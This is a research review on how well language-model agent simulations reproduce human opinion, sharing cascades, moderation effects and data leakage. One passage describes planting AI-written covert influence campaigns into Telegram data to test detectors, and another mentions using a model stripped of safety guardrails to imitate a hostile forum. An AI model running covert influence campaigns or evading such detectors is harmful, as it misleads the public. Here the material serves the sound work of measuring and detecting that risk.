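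To see how accurate an agent could reasonably be, the researchers had participants repeat the main measures after two weeks. People gave the same answer to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 79.5% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. Agents given only demographic information scored 60.4%, those given the interview scored 69.4%, and those given both the interview and other survey answers scored 72.8%. Agents with both sources therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between the simple guess and people's own consistency, while those with only demographics closed about a twentieth.

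Park and colleagues got an even higher score by fine-tuning Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. This raised the model's score from 69.0% to 75.2%. When they trained it on demographics instead of the interviews and surveys, it scored only 62.2%. Boosted decision trees, a conventional statistical method, scored 72.6% after training on other people's answers to the same questions. Claude did equally well without being given any such answers, which would help a modeller who has a new question.

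The descriptions didn't help with the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents given interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for agents given only demographics and 0.28 for guessing that everyone makes the average choice.

A large study of digital twins, which are language-model copies of particular people, is less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies. The 164 outcomes ranged from views on hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation. The correlation between people and their twins averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.145 for agents given only demographic information.

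Peng and colleagues also scored accuracy by how close the simulated answers were to the real ones, with 1 meaning identical. The twins scored 0.748, agents with demographics alone 0.746, and a model with no information about the person 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629, so "75% accurate" can sound more impressive than it is. Using the twins to estimate the average answer was typically about as accurate as asking ten people.

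Peng and colleagues give an example of how accuracy differs from correlation. Two people rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. If the agents simulating them both answer 3, each is off by one point and the simulation misses the difference between the people. If the agents answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but their answers now show which person feels less in control. This would be enough to decide whom to target with a message, but not to estimate how many people it would persuade.

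The two projects' results probably differ more because of the questions they asked than the models they used. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, but GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, a model trained to predict human behaviour, didn't do better overall. Most of Park and colleagues' success came on a standard attitude survey, and the interviews directly contained the answers to about a tenth of the scored questions, even after the researchers had removed overlapping questions. Peng and colleagues' digital twins faced new tasks and materials. A chatbot's argument is also new material, so their result is probably the better guide to how well a persuasion simulation would work. They also found lower correlations on political questions, which are the usual subject of such simulations.

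### Lost variety

Even good descriptions leave the agents too similar to one another. Park and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the agents' survey answers was 70% of the human figure when the agents were given only demographics, and 87% when they were given interviews and surveys. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Newer models don't necessarily do better, since the older GPT-4o lost little variety in Park and colleagues' demographic test. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found that prompt changes that improve the match with individuals can worsen the match with the overall distribution of answers.

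Agents' attitudes can also match their ideology too closely. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among the people in Park and colleagues' sample, but 0.57 among agents given only demographic information and 0.38 among those given the fullest descriptions. Such a simulated public has too few conservatives who favour liberal policies and too few liberals who oppose them, so it would probably understate how far a message could spread from one political camp to the other.

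In *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (PNAS, May 2026), Xie, Liang and colleagues found a similar problem beyond attitudes. They compared data from 15 language models with seven social surveys, four of which followed the same people over time. They checked single distributions, relationships between variables, predictions of outcomes, and the order of life events such as marriage. When the models had little information about a person, they tended to reduce the variety of real lives to a few simplified types. Preliminary results suggested that training on social science data helps.

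Many simulation studies don't check whether their agents vary as much as people do. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 prominent studies that used language-model agents. Fourteen compared the agents' average with some kind of human evidence, but only nine looked at variance, and most of those found less of it than among people. Nine of the 21 asked questions for which variety is especially important, such as where a tipping point lies, and only four of these nine checked both the average and variance.

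A small threshold model shows why this matters for the spread of a rumour. Ten people all know one another. The first shares a rumour unprompted, the second shares it once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Each share triggers the next, so the rumour reaches everyone.

Suppose a simulation gets the average threshold right but shrinks the spread of thresholds to 87% of its real size, the figure from Park and colleagues' best survey results. The lowest threshold rises from 0 to about 0.6, so even the most eager person waits for somebody else to share the rumour first, and it never starts. If a campaign adds one fake account that shares the rumour, everyone ends up sharing it. In the simulation, the fake account would appear to cause the whole cascade, although in reality the rumour would have spread just as far without it.

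A simulation with too little variety can also leave out people at the other end, who would never share the rumour or change their minds. Without them, a simulated campaign might win over the whole population when a real one would win over only half. The error can therefore make AI influence look stronger or weaker, depending on which people are missing, so researchers need to compare the whole distribution with human data, not just the average.

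### Imitating what users write

In most simulations with language-model agents, the agents also write posts, which influence other agents. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2026) tested how closely a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, could imitate real posts and replies on X. It used political discussions in English and German from the first half of 2023 and compared a prompted model with versions fine-tuned on users' own messages.

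The prompted model mostly wrote too much. Its imitations of politicians' English posts were 63% longer than the originals, and its imitations of ordinary users' German replies were almost twice as long. Fine-tuning helped most with English replies. The correlation between the sentiment of the imitated and real replies rose from 0.39 to 0.59, and for offensive language it rose from 0.38 to 0.57. Even after fine-tuning, the imitated German replies resembled the originals much less than the English ones did.

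Münker and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict whether a user would reply to a post. It was right about 98% of the time in English and 70% in German, where guessing would be right half the time. The English score probably overstates how well the model predicts users' choices, because the researchers treated every post a user hadn't answered as one the user had decided to ignore, when the user may never have seen it. A model could then score well by learning which users were likely to see which posts.

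They conclude that fine-tuning is necessary, and that a simulation should stay within the setting where its agents were tested. Larger models might need less fine-tuning, but size alone hasn't solved the problem. *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication* tested nine open-weight models on three platforms and found that even the best imitations were still distinguishable from human text.

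Getting the tone of ordinary users wrong in a simulation affects the comparison between human and AI messages. An AI campaign would stand out less among agents that all write long, tidy posts than it would on a real platform, and it would meet less hostility if the agents were too polite.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The strongest evidence in favour of language-model agents comes from testing whether they can predict the average effect of an experiment, rather than each person's responses. In *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in each version of each experiment, then used the difference between the average responses to predict the effect.

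The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in an earlier version of the study. The correlation was also high for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so data leakage can't explain the whole result. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlation was lower but still comparable with that of expert forecasters.

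This is compatible with large errors about individuals. If a model overstates everyone's support for a policy by ten points, the error disappears when the researcher subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's. Predicted effects can also correlate strongly with real ones but be the wrong size. Predictions of 3, 6 and 9 points correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 3, and Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. Its predictions could therefore help a researcher choose the most promising of several messages, but would exaggerate how many people that message would persuade.

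Simulations that predict people's answers well can still misestimate the effect of a message. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. Three older, inexpensive language models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regression did. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about nine percentage points on average, twice the error of the regressions, which had the advantage of being fitted to the human data.

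Li and Ji then chose the prompt whose simulated answers best matched those of people who hadn't seen any message, as a careful modeller might. This prompt made the predicted effects less accurate in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku, the average error in the predicted effect on climate action rose from 8 to 44 points. Calibrating a simulation to everyday opinion can therefore make its estimates of persuasion less accurate.

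The agents also linked belief and action too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among people but 0.39 among GPT-4o mini's agents, and it reached 0.75 when the model was prompted to reason from values to behaviour. In the petition experiments described earlier, attitude change also poorly predicted who signed. Agents that act on every new belief would also share messages too readily, so a simulation would overestimate a persuasive message's reproduction number.

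### The size of the persuasion effect

An error in the average effect is probably the most serious kind when estimating a campaign's total impact, because every later stage of the simulation builds on it. If the error were always the same, modellers could correct for it, for example by dividing agents' reactions by three if they were always three times too strong.

Tests of recent models suggest that no such fixed correction exists. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 typically overstated effects by a factor of 8.2 when given demographic descriptions and 4.9 when given interviews and surveys. These experiments covered subjects such as blame and fairness, not chatbot persuasion. Part of the overstatement arises because simulated answers vary less than people's. The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, and a smaller standard deviation makes the same shift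 look larger. But a spread 70% as wide as people's would inflate effects only by a factor of about 1.4, so most of the overstatement must have another cause.

*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 erred in the opposite direction. In an experiment with about 4,000 people, a message about social norms changed beliefs about those norms by 0.351 SD, but simulated participants' beliefs changed by only 0.065 SD, less than a fifth as much. Dividing by 4.9 to correct for Opus's exaggeration would have made this estimate even worse. The gap is large, but the researchers chose to emphasize this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs to be replicated.

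The human effects on intentions were too small for the test to show whether the same simulation was accurate. The simulation matched the human effect within the allowed margin on three of four measures, but assuming that the message had no effect at all did so on all four.

Even the direction of the error can depend on the choice of model. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. Eight models played the posters and judged 3,016 successful replies and the same number of unsuccessful ones. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of these may not be real errors, because a poster who didn't acknowledge a reply may not have read it.

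Half of the replies in Chen and colleagues' study had persuaded the real poster, by design. Judging by the error rates they report, GLM-4.7 accepted about a third of all the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%. All eight models were harder to persuade when prompted to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster. GPT-5.5 matched the posters' reactions most often, but it too more often accepted a reply that hadn't persuaded the poster than rejected one that had.

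A modeller can avoid much of this uncertainty by adjusting the agents to match the effect size measured in a human experiment with the same message. No such experiment exists for a new argument from a more persuasive chatbot, so the modeller has to rely on the agents' own reactions, which might be several times too strong or too weak.

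## Simulated cascades and platforms compared with recorded ones

Errors in individual agents can cancel out or build up once the agents interact, so researchers also have to compare whole simulated populations with records of what people did. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed how often researchers do this. Starting from a database search in March 2025, they selected 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to reproduce human social behaviour, and sorted the studies' checks into five kinds. Some studies had more than one main check, so the counts for the five kinds add up to more than 35.

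| Kind of check | Example | Studies using it as a main check |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Crowd-workers or another language model rate how believable the agents seem | 12 |
| Well-known social patterns | False political news spreads faster than other false news, as in earlier research | 14 |
| Human data | A simulated cascade has the same speed and size as one on Twitter | 12 |
| Other models | The results resemble those of an earlier simulation | 2 |
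| Internal consistency | The results hold when the researchers change the prompt | 1 |

Many of the studies did not meet Larooij and Törnberg's minimum standard, which requires a relevant check, human evidence and repeated runs. Fifteen of the 35 relied entirely on subjective assessments, such as whether a conversation seemed believable. Others used human data but did not test what the simulation was meant to show. For instance, showing that agents write like real users does little to validate a simulation of how feed algorithms affect sharing. Most studies reported only one run, so their results could be due to chance.

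Larooij and Törnberg link the use of single runs to the cost of language models. In their example, 100 agents with ten interactions per step make 100,000 queries in 100 steps. In June 2025, those queries cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Ten runs would have cost about $50 to $1,000, so cost is a good reason not to repeat runs only when the simulation is much larger or the study would need repeated runs at hundreds of settings.

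### The OASIS replay of 198 rumours

Comparisons of cascades mostly use three measures. Suppose Ana posts a rumour and three people repost it from her. A fifth person reposts it from one of those three, and a sixth reposts it from the fifth. The cascade's size is six people, its depth is three reposts (the longest chain), and its maximum breadth is three people (the most who are the same number of reposts away from Ana).

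Yang and colleagues used these measures to test OASIS, their simulator of X and Reddit, on 198 real cascades from two collections of Twitter rumours, Twitter15 and Twitter16. Each record covered 100 to 700 users and the path the rumour took among them. The researchers created an agent for each user from that user's profile, past posts, follow links and hours of activity. They then introduced the original post and compared the simulated cascade with the real one over time.

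Their error measure was the normalized root-mean-square error. If $y(t)$ is the real cascade's size at minute $t$ and $\hat y(t)$ the simulated size, the error over $T$ minutes is

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\hat y(t)-y(t)\bigr)^2}$$

Normalizing divides this by a measure of the real curve's size, such as its highest value. If a rumour reached 300 people and the simulation was off by 90 throughout, the error would be 30%. OASIS's average error was about 30%.

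Because the errors are squared, an overestimate for one rumour can't cancel an underestimate for another, but the 30% could still be an average of many small errors and a few huge ones. Yang and colleagues' other main result, that size and breadth showed no clear bias, is easier to misread because it comes from curves averaged over all the rumours. If one rumour reached 100 people and another 500, and the simulation swapped the two, the average would be right although each estimate was off by 400. Yang and colleagues warn about this.

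The simulated cascades were clearly too shallow, even though their average size was about right. Yang and colleagues suspect that their recommender captures how prominent accounts broadcast a post, but not how less prominent users pass it along. If so, too many simulated users received posts directly from prominent accounts, and the simulation would exaggerate how much a platform could achieve by silencing a few large accounts.

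Each replay also included only the users in that rumour's record, which limited how far the simulated spread could exceed the recorded spread. The main results include no baseline, such as the average growth curve of the other 197 rumours. Posts spread much less when the researchers removed the recommender, and the simulation matched the record less closely when they made every agent equally active at all hours. They describe no similar test that replaced the language model with a fixed sharing probability, so it's unclear how much the language model contributed.

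### Hateful cascades on Bluesky

*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (Huang, 2026) compared language-model agents with simpler rules in a study of Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Huang started with the 2,000 most-reposted English posts from January to mid-April 2026, then used two language models and a manual check to choose three hateful posts and a harmless one about entertainment. The hateful posts used coded or indirect language instead of slurs or threats.

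| Subject of the post | Size | Depth | Attached directly to the original post | Reachable through follow links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people | 2,241 | 6 | 84% | 8% |
| Muslims | 2,714 | 4 | 93% | 15% |
| Diversity programmes | 2,929 | 5 | 88% | 24% |
| Entertainment | 3,919 | 40 | 26% | 87% |

The last column matters most for simulation. Huang ran the independent cascade model on the network of follow links among the reposters, with the sharing probability set to 100%. Even if everyone who could see a hateful post through someone they followed had reposted it, the cascade would have reached only 8% to 24% of its real size. Most of the reposters must have found the post some other way. Huang suggests that Bluesky's algorithmic feeds carried it, which seems likely, although search results, quote posts or links from other sites would produce the same shortfall.

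Many of the models described earlier let messages travel only along ties between people. On these three posts, such a model would have missed at least three-quarters of the cascade, however well its agents imitated people. A modeller could match the total only by adding ties that don't exist.

The figures on shape are less informative. Bluesky's data show who reposted a post and when, but not where they saw it. Huang assumed that people got it from the most recent earlier reposter they followed, and attached everyone else directly to the original. In the cascade about transgender people, this attached 1,891 people directly to the original post. At most 182 people could have received it through follow links, so at least 1,709 of the 1,891 were attached to it only because their source is unknown. The cascade's star shape therefore mostly reflects the same missing links, and is not separate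 evidence that people reposted from the original author.

A language model classified between 97% and 99.7% of the people who reposted the three hateful posts as hostile to the targeted group or cause, based on their profiles and recent posts. But for three more hateful posts that Huang added, only 1% to 20% of reposters were hostile, many of the others supported the targeted group, and the cascades were 24 to 38 reposts deep. Huang attributes the difference to the more explicit and confrontational wording of the added posts, which provoked people to repost them in protest. That's plausible, but Huang drew the distinction after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new cascades.

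### Language-model agents against simple rules

Huang simulated the three original hateful cascades with several methods. In the main one, GPT-4o mini estimated the probability that a user would repost a post, given the user's profile, the post's text, and the number and kind of followed accounts that had already reposted it. The simpler methods used a fixed probability or one that depended on a single characteristic. Because simulated reposts couldn't spread across missing follow links under any method, Huang compared features that don't depend on the cascade's size. The table shows some of the average errors.

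| Method | Share of hostile reposters (percentage points) | Similarity in past hostility | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agents with profiles | 1.00 | 0.079 | 0.73 |
| Fixed sharing probability | 0.67 | 0.039 | 1.06 |
| Probability based on past hostility | 0.69 | 0.014 | 1.06 |
| Language model without profiles | 0.33 | 0.171 | 0.57 |

The second measure is how much more often reposts than follow links connect people with the same record of engaging with hateful content. Structural virality is the average number of steps between pairs of people in the cascade. It is about 2 if everyone reposts directly from the original and rises as repost chains get longer.

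The simple rules were more accurate than the agents with profiles on the first two measures and less accurate on the third, structural virality. But the agents' advantage on the third means little. The real cascades had structural viralities of 2.51, 2.16 and 2.29, so assuming that everyone reposted from the original would give an average error of about 0.32, less than half that of the agents.

The errors on the first measure are small for all methods because the simulated population included only people who had actually reposted the post. If 98% of them are hostile, almost any selection from them will be about 98% hostile. A more useful test would also include people who saw the post and ignored it, and measure how well each method predicts who shares it.

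Huang thinks the agents' main advantage is that they respond to a post's content. With the hateful posts, 98% to 100% of the simulated reposters were hostile, and with the entertainment post none were. Rules that ignore the text couldn't produce this difference. However, the prompt already included much of this pattern in its guidelines: hostile users with a record of engaging with such content share inflammatory posts 70% to 95% of the time, sympathetic users share them 20% to 50% of the time in order to object, and most people share uncontroversial posts that fit their interests. The results therefore show that GPT-4o mini can follow these guidelines, but not that it can predict how Bluesky users behave without them.

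Huang asked the model for predictions because telling it to play the user had distorted the results of an early version. In that version, the model agreed to share hateful posts at most 5% of the time and the harmless post 92% of the time, partly because it refused the role. A modeller who didn't notice the refusals would conclude that hateful posts hardly spread.

The results also depended on the choice of model. Huang emphasizes that only the full set of agents got the direction of the second measure right for the post about transgender people, where reposts connected similar people slightly less often than follow links did. When Qwen3.5 9B replaced GPT-4o mini, the direction reversed for both this post and the post about diversity programmes, making the first result wrong and the second right.

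### Moderation tests on the same cascades

Huang then used the agents to test four ways of slowing the hateful posts, and checked how much each one also reduced the harmless cascade:

- **Delay.** Holding a post for 30 minutes removed 0.7% of hateful reposts. Holding it for six hours removed 42%, and 13% of the harmless ones.
- **Removing accounts.** Taking out the 10% of users with the strongest record of engaging with hateful content shrank two of the hateful cascades by 7.5% and 12.9%, and the harmless one by 5.7%. The third hateful cascade grew.
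- **Warning labels.** A notice that the post might be hateful enlarged the hateful cascades by an average of about 20% and shrank the harmless one by 30%.
- **Cutting chains.** Allowing reposts only from the original removed 12% of hateful reposts and 74% of harmless ones.

Huang prefers removing accounts when the follow network is dense, but presents all four results as hypotheses for platforms to test. Some of the results follow from how the simulation works. To model the delay, Huang simulated the whole cascade and then deleted every repost from the first six hours, as if those people would never have shared the post later. A real delay might only postpone their reposts. Chance is a likely explanation for the cascade that grew when accounts were removed, because taking people out of a network rarely helps a post spread and at most 182 users were reachable.

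The most surprising result is that warning labels can make a post spread further. Huang repeated the test with five wordings of the label in three positions. In all 15 versions, the cascade about transgender people grew by 29% to 48%, while the one about diversity programmes grew by at most 5% and the one about Muslims hardly changed. Huang connects this to the "implied truth effect", in which posts without a label seem more accurate when others carry one, but that doesn't explain why a labelled post would spread further.

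A simpler explanation is that the prompt may have led the model to raise its estimates. The prompt had already stated that hostile users readily share inflammatory posts, and the label saying that moderators had flagged the post identified it as inflammatory. A real user who saw the label would not have been given those guidelines.

The tests also cover only the part of each cascade that could spread through follow links. If feeds carried the rest, the obvious intervention to test would be a change in how the feed ranks posts, which this simulation can't test because it has no feed.

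### A war outside the calibration data

For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging app Telegram, mostly about geopolitics and the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. They built and tuned their simulation with data from March to May 2025, then tested it on June to August, which included the twelve-day war between Iran and Israel in June.

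On Telegram, channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's messages, so each agent in TeleTwin is a channel instead of a person. Qwen2.5 72B, an open-weight model, played 100 channels. For each one, it received the channel's description, eight of its old posts, and recent messages from the channels it usually forwarded. For another 20 channels, which belonged to governments and state media, the program replayed the real messages at their original times. The agents could therefore read about the war, but they weren't told that there was a crisis or that they should post more.

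The main baseline had no language model. It reused each channel's old posts and raised the posting rate when the official channels posted more.

| | TeleTwin | Baseline | Real channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the real daily number of messages about the conflict | 0.86 | 0.64 | |
| Messages about the conflict on the war's first day, relative to the week before | 2.2 times | 1.4 times | 10.6 times |
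| Share of all messages about the conflict | 52% | 22% | 27% |
| Forwarded messages that reached at least four channels | 3.2% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Largest cascade, in channels | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Overlap with the real forwarding links | 22% | 43% | |

TeleTwin was better at showing when attention to the conflict rose and fell. This is one of the better results for language-model agents because the modellers fitted nothing to the test period and compared the outcome with a baseline. But the baseline responded to the official channels' posts on every subject. A simple rule that counted only their messages about the conflict, which also needs no language model, would have been harder to beat.

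The high correlation also doesn't show how weak the reaction was, because it reflects the timing of the peaks and not their height. The reaction was weak partly because the agents talked about the conflict too much on ordinary days, which left less room for a jump. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis matched the sample posts in the prompts to each channel's usual mix of subjects, the jump on the first day rose to 3.0 times the previous week's level. The real jump was still more than three times as large.

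The oversized cascades are a bigger problem for anyone estimating how far AI-made misinformation could spread. Agents running on the same model tended to forward the same striking messages, whereas real channels kept to their habitual sources. A false story of the kind these agents tended to forward would therefore spread too widely in TeleTwin. The baseline's cascades were too small because its channels chose what to forward independently. Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran the main simulation only once, so the size of these errors is uncertain.

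Tuning the simulation also showed that prompts are a poor way to control how often agents act. Small changes in wording moved the share of forwarded messages between 2% and 24%, compared with about 10% in the real data. The final program set the number of forwards from each channel's history and used the model only to choose which messages to forward. OASIS, by contrast, relies on a line in the prompt to keep its agents from sharing too much.

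### Text that is too uniform

The agents' posts were also too similar to one another. Antonakaki and Ioannidis counted how often different channels published posts with nearly the same meaning within six hours of each other, and adjusted for how much each channel posted. The median channel scored 0.14 in the real data and 6.1 in TeleTwin, about 40 times as high.

This ruined the purpose for which they had built TeleTwin, which was to test methods of detecting covert AI campaigns. They invented campaigns in which five to 20 fake channels pushed the same fictional claim, with a language model rewording it for each channel. When they planted these campaigns in the real data, a detector that looks for posts with similar meanings ranked the fake channels above practically all the others, as long as each channel pushed the claim four times a day. Inside TeleTwin it did little better than guessing,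 because the ordinary channels already looked like a coordinated campaign. (The fake channels also published more ordinary posts there, which made them somewhat harder to find.)

In TeleTwin, some ordinary channels also repeated the campaign's claims. In two runs of a campaign that reworded its message, they published 46 and 31 posts restating a claim within a day of the campaign posting it. They published none when the campaign's posts never appeared in their feeds. Exposure therefore led to repetition in the simulation, which is the effect a modeller of AI influence wants to measure. But because the agents converge so readily on the same messages, they probably also repeat planted claims too readily, and the researchers had no human data on repetition after exposure.

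### Thirty simulated months of a forum

Repeated runs can show whether a mismatch between a simulation and real data is typical or an accident. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 runs of a simulation with 30 separate months of data from the technology section of Voat, a now-defunct forum similar to Reddit with a largely right-wing membership. The agents ran on the Y Social platform and used a version of Mistral 24B without safety guardrails, because ordinary commercial models tend to be too polite for such a forum.

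The simulated months had an average of 610 users and 593 new threads, close to the real averages of 591 and 569. However, the researchers had set the population's growth and the agents' posting rates using ten other months from the same forum. The match shows that the calibration carried over to different months, but it is only weak evidence that the agents behave like people.

The simulation matched the real forum less well on features that the researchers had not set directly. In the real forum, the most active 1% of users, about six people, typically started 30% of the threads, compared with 5% in the simulation. The densely connected core of the network contained 5% of users in the real forum and 20% in the simulation. Simulated users also returned to the same partner less often, probably because the agents had no memory of earlier conversations. An influence campaign that won over the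 six busiest users would have far more effect on the real forum than on the simulated one.

A classifier rated the simulated text only somewhat more toxic overall than the real text (0.143 against 0.119 on a scale from 0 to 1), because two errors partly offset each other. The simulated opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as the real ones, while the simulated comments were less toxic. People on Voat mostly opened with a neutral link and became hostile in the replies.

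The number of threads varied more than four times as much between real months as between the 30 simulated runs. The simulation left out whatever made some months on Voat busy and others quiet, such as outside news or changes in membership. Using the spread of repeated runs as a forecast's margin of error would therefore make that margin far too narrow. The variation between real months also made the test easier for the simulation to pass, because the researchers counted a feature as matching if the confidence intervals of the real and simulated averages overlapped, and the intervals for the real months were wide.

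### Data leakage

A simulation can also reproduce a recorded cascade because the language model was trained on text describing the outcome. The rumours in Yang and colleagues' study date from 2016 or earlier, and Llama 3, the model that played the users, came out in 2024. Its training text may well have included articles saying which of the rumours were false and who had believed them. The simulation could then look more accurate than it is, if the model has memorised which stories became popular. It could also become less accurate, if agents decline to share a story because the training text included a later debunking by fact-checkers. In both cases, the result is weak evidence of how the agents would react to a new rumour.

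Leakage can occur even if the model hasn't memorized a cascade. Larooij and Törnberg consider it a serious risk when studies validate their agents against well-known social patterns, because the model's training data probably describes those patterns. This was the most common kind of validation in the studies they reviewed.

Filtering out known texts is not enough to prevent leakage. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that paraphrased or translated test material can get past the usual filters and still raise a model's score. Audits of popular question-answering tests found that between 1% and 45% of the material had leaked into training data.

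Researchers sometimes guard against leakage by splitting their dataset, but this doesn't remove anything the language model learned in its own training. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Ahead of the Spread*, simulated how news items would spread in order to detect false ones early. They call their method of creating agents leakage-free because the personas came only from the training portion of the data, without labels saying which stories were true. But many of the stories came from fact-checking websites, and the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, which may have read the published verdicts.

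### The dispute over the naming game

The sharpest argument about leakage concerns a "naming game" experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli. In each round, the program pairs up agents from a population, and each agent chooses a name from a list. A pair succeeds if both agents choose the same name. Although no agent can see the whole population, the agents eventually all settle on one name. The researchers presented this as a social convention that emerged spontaneously.

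Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, replied that the models' training data had included descriptions of such games. They showed a model the experiment's instructions and asked whether it recognized the setup, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. The model identified a coordination game, recommended repeating the successful choice, and predicted rapid agreement on one name. If a model can give these answers before playing, agreement among its copies is not evidence that conventions emerge from their interaction.

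Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argued that this knowledge can't explain their results. When they asked several models whether they were playing against one person or a whole population, every answer was one person. The recommended strategy for a two-player game is to stick with the first name that works. In a population, that strategy would lead different pairs to stick with different names and make general agreement harder to reach, so the agents must have adjusted to the partners they met.

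Other results also suggest that the models were not reproducing a memorized outcome. A small group of agents that always chose another name could overturn an established convention, and populations running on Llama 3.1 70B sometimes switched names without such a group. Nothing in the training text determines which name should win. The researchers concede that leakage can spoil other experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. When the researchers asked models about this game, most generated replies that attributed their choices to published research.

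Flint Ashery and colleagues make a good case that recall alone doesn't explain what happened in their populations. Their argument depends on the naming game having no correct ending that a model could remember, so it doesn't extend to replays of real cascades, such as a famous rumour, where a model could remember how things ended. It also doesn't show that people would behave like the agents. The switches in the Llama populations are good evidence against leakage because they depend on the particular model, but that dependence also makes them unlikely to tell us much about human conventions.

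### Tests on events after training

A researcher can look for leakage by altering the event. In one study in Larooij and Törnberg's review, researchers simulated the outbreak of historical wars and checked how the outcome changed when they revealed the countries' names or added false background facts. If agents still start the same war at the same time after the reasons for it have been removed, the model is probably reproducing history from its training data. Researchers could test a rumour the same way by changing the people and places in it. But this only catches leakage that depends on the altered details, and a changed rumour has no real cascade to compare with the simulated one.

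The cleaner solution is to simulate an event that happened after the model was trained. TeleTwin does this, since Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, nine months before the war. The Bluesky study does too, because GPT-4o mini came out in July 2024 and the posts date from 2026. But that study's prompt supplied much of the information that the training text could not. A proper test has to keep the outcome out of the training data, the prompt and the settings.

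Such tests also become outdated as new models are released. Newer models were probably trained on text about the June 2025 war, so anyone rebuilding TeleTwin with one of them would have to find a more recent event and collect new data.

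## Simulations of moderation, fact-checking and regulation

How far AI influence spreads also depends on how platforms and governments respond. A rumour that a platform deletes within ten minutes reaches far fewer people than one that stays up for a week, so a risk estimate that leaves out these responses will probably be too high.

A simulation can represent moderation or fact-checking in several ways. It can delete a post after a set delay. It can lower the chance that readers share the post, for instance from 1% to 0.7% once a fact-check appears under it. It can change the ranking so that fewer people see the post. Or it can include an institution that acts on what it observes, such as a moderation team that reviews a post once 50 users have reported it. The delay then depends on how fast the post spreads, because a popular post collects 50 reports sooner. Some models treat the correction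 as a rival message. *Controlling the Misinformation Diffusion in Social Media* (2024), for example, describes the SBFC model, in which agents are susceptible to a hoax, believe it or know that it is false, and can forget what they have learned.

### How removal lowers the reproduction number

Suppose each share of a post leads to R further shares, half of them within a time $h$ (the half-life), half of the rest within the next $h$, and so on. If the platform deletes every copy once it has been up for a time $\Delta$, each share leads to only

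$$R_\Delta = R\,\bigl(1 - 2^{-\Delta/h}\bigr)$$

further shares, and the expected size of the cascade falls from $1/(1-R)$ to $1/(1-R_\Delta)$. The table applies this to two posts with an R of 0.9. Their half-lives are the ones that Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, cite for Twitter (24 minutes) and Instagram (20 hours).

| Removal after | R, Twitter post | Expected size | R, Instagram post | Expected size |
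|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 24 hours | 0.90 | 10 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| 4 hours | 0.90 | 9.9 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| 1 hour | 0.74 | 3.9 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| 10 minutes | 0.23 | 1.3 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

Four hours is ten half-lives for the Twitter post, so deleting it then achieves almost nothing, while the Instagram post has barely started to spread. A platform where posts spread quickly has to act within the first couple of hours to make much difference.

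Removal also achieves more when R is high, because chains of shares are longer and the platform has more chances to interrupt them. Deleting copies after an hour shrinks the Twitter cascade by 61%, but would shrink it by only 15% if R were 0.5.

### Removal deadlines in European law

Schneider and Rizoiu made a more detailed version of this calculation for the European Union's Digital Services Act, using Twitter posts from the second half of 2022. For posts tagged #climatescam, they estimated a median R of 0.75 and a half-life of about 7 minutes. For #americafirst, the figures were 0.44 and 14 minutes. They calculated that removing harmful posts after 24 hours would avoid 29% of the harm for #climatescam and 13% for #americafirst.

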